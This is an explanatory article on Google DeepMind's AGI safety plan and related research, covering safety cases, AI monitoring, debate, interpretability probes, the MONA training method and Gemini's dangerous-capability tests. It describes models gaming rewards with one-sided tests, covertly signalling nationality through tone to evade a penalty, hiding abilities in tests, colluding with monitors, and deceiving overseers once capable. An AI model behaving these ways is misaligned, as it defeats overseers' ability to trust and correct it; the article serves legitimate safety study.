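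The second line of defence limits the damage if a model is misaligned anyway. Google would treat the model like an employee it does not trust, restricting what it can access and having other AI systems monitor what it does. Monitors that use little compute would check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable ones.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Before relying on a system, Google would need a safety case, meaning an argument that the system will not cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues described four kinds that address misalignment and said what each still lacks.

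| Kind of safety case | Argument | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried | A replacement for when models become capable enough, which may be soon; a misaligned model might also hide its abilities in tests |
| Supervision | Monitors would notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it | Assurance that AI monitors will not collude with the system they are watching |
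| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the system pursues it | A way to show that this holds in all the situations the system may meet |
| Understanding | Analysis of the system's internal workings shows that it produces only safe outputs | Far better methods of interpretability |

Only safety cases based on inability or supervision were concrete enough to use in 2025, and the authors expected neither to be enough for highly capable systems. The plan therefore has no finished safety case for the systems that would need one most. Mowshowitz loved the idea of safety cases for AGI but did not know how anyone would make one.

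### How the plan differs from those of Anthropic and OpenAI

Shah and colleagues considered their plan closest to Anthropic's, but with much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They said OpenAI focused on automating alignment research, while they saw automation as a way to speed up that research rather than the main goal. In *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, Nolan (2025) described these remarks as "subtle jabs" at rivals, including a charge that OpenAI was too focused on alignment research. Shah and colleagues' wording is milder, and they disagree with OpenAI about the role of automation rather than the amount of alignment research.

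DeepMind's approach is also closer to OpenAI's than it appears. The authors expect that if superintelligence ever comes, automated researchers will already have replaced human ones, with each generation of aligned AI helping to align the next. This requires training to succeed, because monitoring may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster but cannot make it try its best to align its successor. Mowshowitz saw this handover as the core of the plan and regretted it, because aligning a more capable system is among the hardest tasks anyone could give an AI.

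### Reception

The paper appeared when safety was out of favour with many governments. Shortly before, at a summit in Paris, Pichai had said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Legg told Axios that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere", though not among researchers, and that AGI "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025).

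Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, praised Google DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found few surprises in the plan, which combines imperfect defences much as other laboratories do. He was perplexed that such statements attracted so little attention. He imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people, and a worried customer then finding that Chrysler had the same problem. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that the effort was admirable but that "much more is needed", because companies were far closer to building superhuman AI than to knowing how to control it.

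Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argued that AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson replied to Nolan that the approach did not depend on a strict definition and could apply to more than one. That is a fair reply for the safeguards, because Google tests for particular abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and not for AGI as a whole. But Khlaaf's objection still counts against the forecast for 2030, because nobody can check it without agreeing on what would qualify as AGI.

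Another dispute was over whether AI can speed up its own development in a runaway loop. Shah and colleagues called this plausible but not proven, relying partly on an economic model of research. In that model, λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the research effort. This multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress keeps accelerating only if λ is greater than β.

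The best data, from computer chess, gave a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If β were 1, the growth rate would fall by about 11% with each doubling. Median estimates for other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic, and holds the number of computers fixed, which makes it too cautious. This evidence justifies preparing for a runaway loop but is too weak to predict one. Google DeepMind's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon still found no significant acceleration of the whole research process.

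Critics also object to plans for future catastrophes on the grounds that AI is already doing harm. Shah and colleagues accepted that other risks matter, but limited the paper to severe ones because developers cannot take a wait-and-see approach to them. Dragan and colleagues added that studying present harms helps researchers understand later, more severe ones. Neither answer settles how a company should divide its staff between present and future harms.

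The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz, who called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He said GPT-3 and GPT-4 had looked like jumps, at least from the outside, and he expected larger ones. One of the paper's authors replied that the plan was meant to handle bigger jumps than those, and that a release that surprises users can look gradual to its developers, but conceded that they could still be wrong.

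This reply does not answer another of Mowshowitz's points, that behaviour can change suddenly even when capability grows smoothly. A system might have no reason to deceive its overseers until it becomes capable enough to succeed. The authors had called such threshold effects the most compelling argument against continuity, but expected their impact to be small because thresholds are common in other technologies and sudden leaps are rare. That comparison is weak reassurance about deception, since other technologies do not change their behaviour when they can avoid detection.

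Mowshowitz also doubted that amplified oversight would keep working as the capability gap between people and AI grew. He suggested testing it by asking people who cannot program to judge AI-written code with AI help. The paper had already cited a similar 2024 experiment by Rein, which had mostly negative results. The paper claimed only that oversight might work on systems moderately more capable than the overseer, not on superintelligence.

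Critics also questioned whether the plan would bind Google. Mowshowitz wanted the company to decide in advance who could raise the alarm after a sudden jump in capabilities and what would happen next, because he expected great pressure not to act. One reader of his critique suspected that Google would ignore or amend any safety plan that interfered with building more capable models. Another reader thought such documents were still useful because they make it respectable for governments to take the risks seriously.

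The paper does not adequately answer the worry about commitment. Shah and colleagues described it as an exploratory research agenda and left out governance, though they acknowledged that governance is at least as important as the technical work. Five months later, Google removed the last mention of a pause from the Frontier Safety Framework.

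## Did research and model releases bear out the plans?

The April 2025 plan relied on methods that Google DeepMind had already begun to test, with mixed results. Debate helped weak judges less than expected from theory, and a leading interpretability method did worse than a much simpler one. A new training method worked in small experiments, but its inventors did not recommend it for current models. In 2025, Google's tests for dangerous capabilities gave an early warning about cyberattacks, but Google released the tested model before publishing the results.

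### Debate with weaker judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models in place of human judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, with one arguing for the right answer to each question and the other for a wrong one. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each.

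Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. This was an easy test, because the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who answered alone was a harder test.

On reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article, and the judge had to rely on the passages they quoted. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering without the article, but all the judges did better when they read the article themselves. Debate helped much less on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as problems in mathematics and logic.

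| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No statistically significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. A single positive result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps.

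Debate looked better when the model could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. During training, a judge that approves a model's mistakes would reinforce them.

The team blamed the judges for most of the disappointing results, partly because the debaters' arguments seemed good. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The researchers also suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates.

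The other 12 debates support this explanation less well. They came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods from models. Six of the errors came from ambiguous questions, and only three from the judge's poor logic or inattention.

The experiments also left out the most important step, training the debaters by rewarding those who win. The team planned to train better judges first and then the debaters. Shah and Farquhar reported in July 2026 that debate experiments took up most of the effort on amplified oversight but had not yet been published. The team had published a study of people checking facts in AI outputs. Evidence gathered by an AI system helped these people a lot, but when they were also shown the system's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate. A debate judge faces the same danger, although the opposing debater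 has a reason to point out bad reasoning.

### Interpretability after sparse autoencoders

A language model represents concepts as overlapping patterns across thousands of internal numbers, called activations, so people can rarely interpret a single activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern matches one recognisable concept.

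In 2024 the team's interpretability research focused mainly on sparse autoencoders. The team published Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma models. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers could not check directly whether the autoencoders had found them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of an indirect check. They reasoned that if the method worked well, it should at least compete with existing methods on some practical task.

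They chose to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

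The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single pattern from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. One based on about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

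The autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in their data, such as harmful and harmless prompts that differed in whether they ended in brackets. Correcting these flaws may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the wrong cues. The test also covered only one task, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared similar detectors on 113 datasets and found no consistent overall advantage for autoencoders either.

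Smith and colleagues made improving the method a lower priority. They still considered the method useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but doubted that it would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

The team then adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem and measure their progress on a proxy task. They helped build probes, the simple method that had won the comparison, into Gemini's defences against misuse. They also look for the causes of suspicious behaviour. In one case, a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself had received ambiguous instructions.

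This change produced useful safeguards sooner, but it did little to support the plan's most ambitious kind of safety case, which relies on understanding a model's internal workings. A probe can flag a harmful request without showing how the model will respond to it.

### MONA: removing the reward for a two-step trick

Amplified oversight is meant to help an overseer understand more of what a model does, while Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to stop the model from learning plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA to prevent tricks that earn a high reward only when several steps are combined.

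In the coding example, a model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. A second model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for correctness, but does not check whether they cover enough different cases. The program's score, which is the share of the tests it passes, counts ten times as much as the score for the tests.

One task was to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. A model might write correct tests with many kinds of triangle, and a program with a small error that passes eight of them. If it instead wrote ten correct tests that all used isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "yes" would pass every test.

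| Strategy | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests and a real attempt | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One-sided tests and a program that always says "yes" | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards for its actions, adds up the rewards from both steps. The one-sided tests get credit for the easy success that follows, so the model learns to write them. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward. Both sets of tests then earn 0.1, so the model gets no extra reward for making its later work easier.

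On its own, this would also remove the reward for useful preparation. MONA therefore adds an overseer's approval, rᴬ, which is a forecast of how much each step will help later. At each step, ordinary training favours the action with the highest sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + r₂ + …, while MONA favours the action with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward. An overseer who knew that good tests cover many cases could give the varied tests a higher rᴬ.

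The forecast must not depend on the actual outcome. If the overseer ran the program before scoring the tests, the one-sided tests would again get credit for the program's perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this in another experiment, where the trick returned once they based approval on simulated outcomes.

DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the coding tasks both in the ordinary way and with MONA, using the same rewards and ten runs of each. After ordinary training, the model's programs scored higher on its own tests but did badly on high-quality tests it had not seen. With MONA, the programs were better, even though they scored lower on the model's own tests.

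In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, and they penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

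The researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by accident, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information, so the penalty was not the cause. They suspected that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

These experiments show that the idea can work, but they are far from realistic. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, and the researchers told the coding model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. MONA cannot prevent a trick that fits into one step, such as a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. It may also prevent a model from learning excellent plans that people would not foresee. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, for example, looked like a blunder to experts until after the game. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using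 MONA on current systems because developers can usually still detect and correct their tricks.

### What the tests of Gemini found

Google began testing Gemini for dangerous capabilities before it had a Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Gemini* (2023), the tests of Gemini 1.0 covered cyberattacks, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-proliferation means that a model acquires resources and runs copies of itself on other machines. To test situational awareness, Google gave the models an incentive to modify the computer systems around them, but the models generally failed to notice opportunities to do so without hints. Their answers to questions about weapons suggested that they were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

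Google DeepMind described most of these tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* in March 2024. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) later listed scores for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of its generation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode, the easiest set of hacking challenges | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
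| Google DeepMind's own hacking challenges | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hacking challenges based on Hack the Box, a training site | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Intermediate steps completed in those tasks | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

In the persuasion tests, Gemini 1.0 Ultra persuaded 18% of participants to click a suspicious link and 14% to run unfamiliar code. These people had signed up for a study and may have trusted the model more than they would trust a stranger online. Human persuaders shifted participants' beliefs toward a false answer to a factual question by an average of 23%, compared with 1% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

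These scores support the team's view that the early models posed no extreme risk. They also show that early warning depends on the choice of test. The score on the easiest hacking challenges more than doubled from one model to the next, while the score on the hardest stayed at zero. The number of completed self-proliferation tasks also stayed the same, although the newer model completed nine more of the intermediate steps.

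Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one of the Framework's cyber Critical Capability Levels, but *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that the model had not reached that level or any other. Google responded to the alert by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards against cyberattacks. On AI research tasks, the model performed worse than human experts on average, but its best attempts at two tasks beat the best expert solutions.

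Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning before it answers, crossed the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyberattack threshold in November, and Google again found that the model had reached no critical level. As planned in the Framework, the alerts prompted Google to prepare before a model reached a critical level. But Google set the thresholds and judged the results itself, so its findings are weaker evidence that the models were below the critical levels.

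### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety. She said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, and critics complained that it gave little detail about the tests.

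The delay raised the question of whether Google had broken the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other companies had signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies pledged to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and to be open with the public about how they did so. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in the assessments.

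In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating these commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside organisations that tested each model. Google told *Time* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

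The Seoul pledge set no deadline for publication, so a late model card did not clearly break it. But the parliamentarians had also complained about when the public learned the test results, and Google's answer addressed only whether tests had taken place. Calling the release experimental did not resolve that complaint, because people were already using the model before outsiders could examine the case for its safety.

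Google has since moved to separate safety reports for its leading models. The report on Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the same month as the model, and gave results for each area of the Framework. Google continued to publish these reports in 2026, including the *Safety & Security Report* on Gemini 4 Argon.

### Putting safety research into practice

Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that carrying out safety work is harder than knowing what to do. He therefore advised people outside AI companies to think of the companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He said the companies do care about safety, but that anyone who proposes a change should explain exactly what to do and why it will not damage anything else.

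Wiblin objected that if any change to Gemini might break something else, the company would find it hard to respond quickly to a new danger. Shah agreed "to some extent", with filters outside the model as the main exception. That difficulty is a good reason to start work on safeguards early, which the Framework's alerts are meant to ensure. Shah and Farquhar gave the probes in Gemini as an example. Adding them affected many parts of Google's infrastructure, and the Framework had helped by getting the work started well before anyone needed them.

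Wiblin also asked whether a new model might be far more capable, or far more malicious, than the one before. Shah still thought a leap in capability was unlikely, as the April 2025 paper had assumed. But he said a model's tendency to misbehave could change significantly between versions, since small changes late in training can have large effects. A developer whose safety case depends on a model's good intentions therefore has to test each new version before release.

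Shah was also sceptical of firm safety commitments and preferred to build up expert oversight. He said that two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to add alignment research to training data so that models could help with that research. Many now wanted to remove it, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or to evade safeguards. A company that had committed to the original idea would now be stuck with it. This is a strong argument against fixing technical methods in advance, but a much weaker one against promising to publish safety results by the time a model is released.
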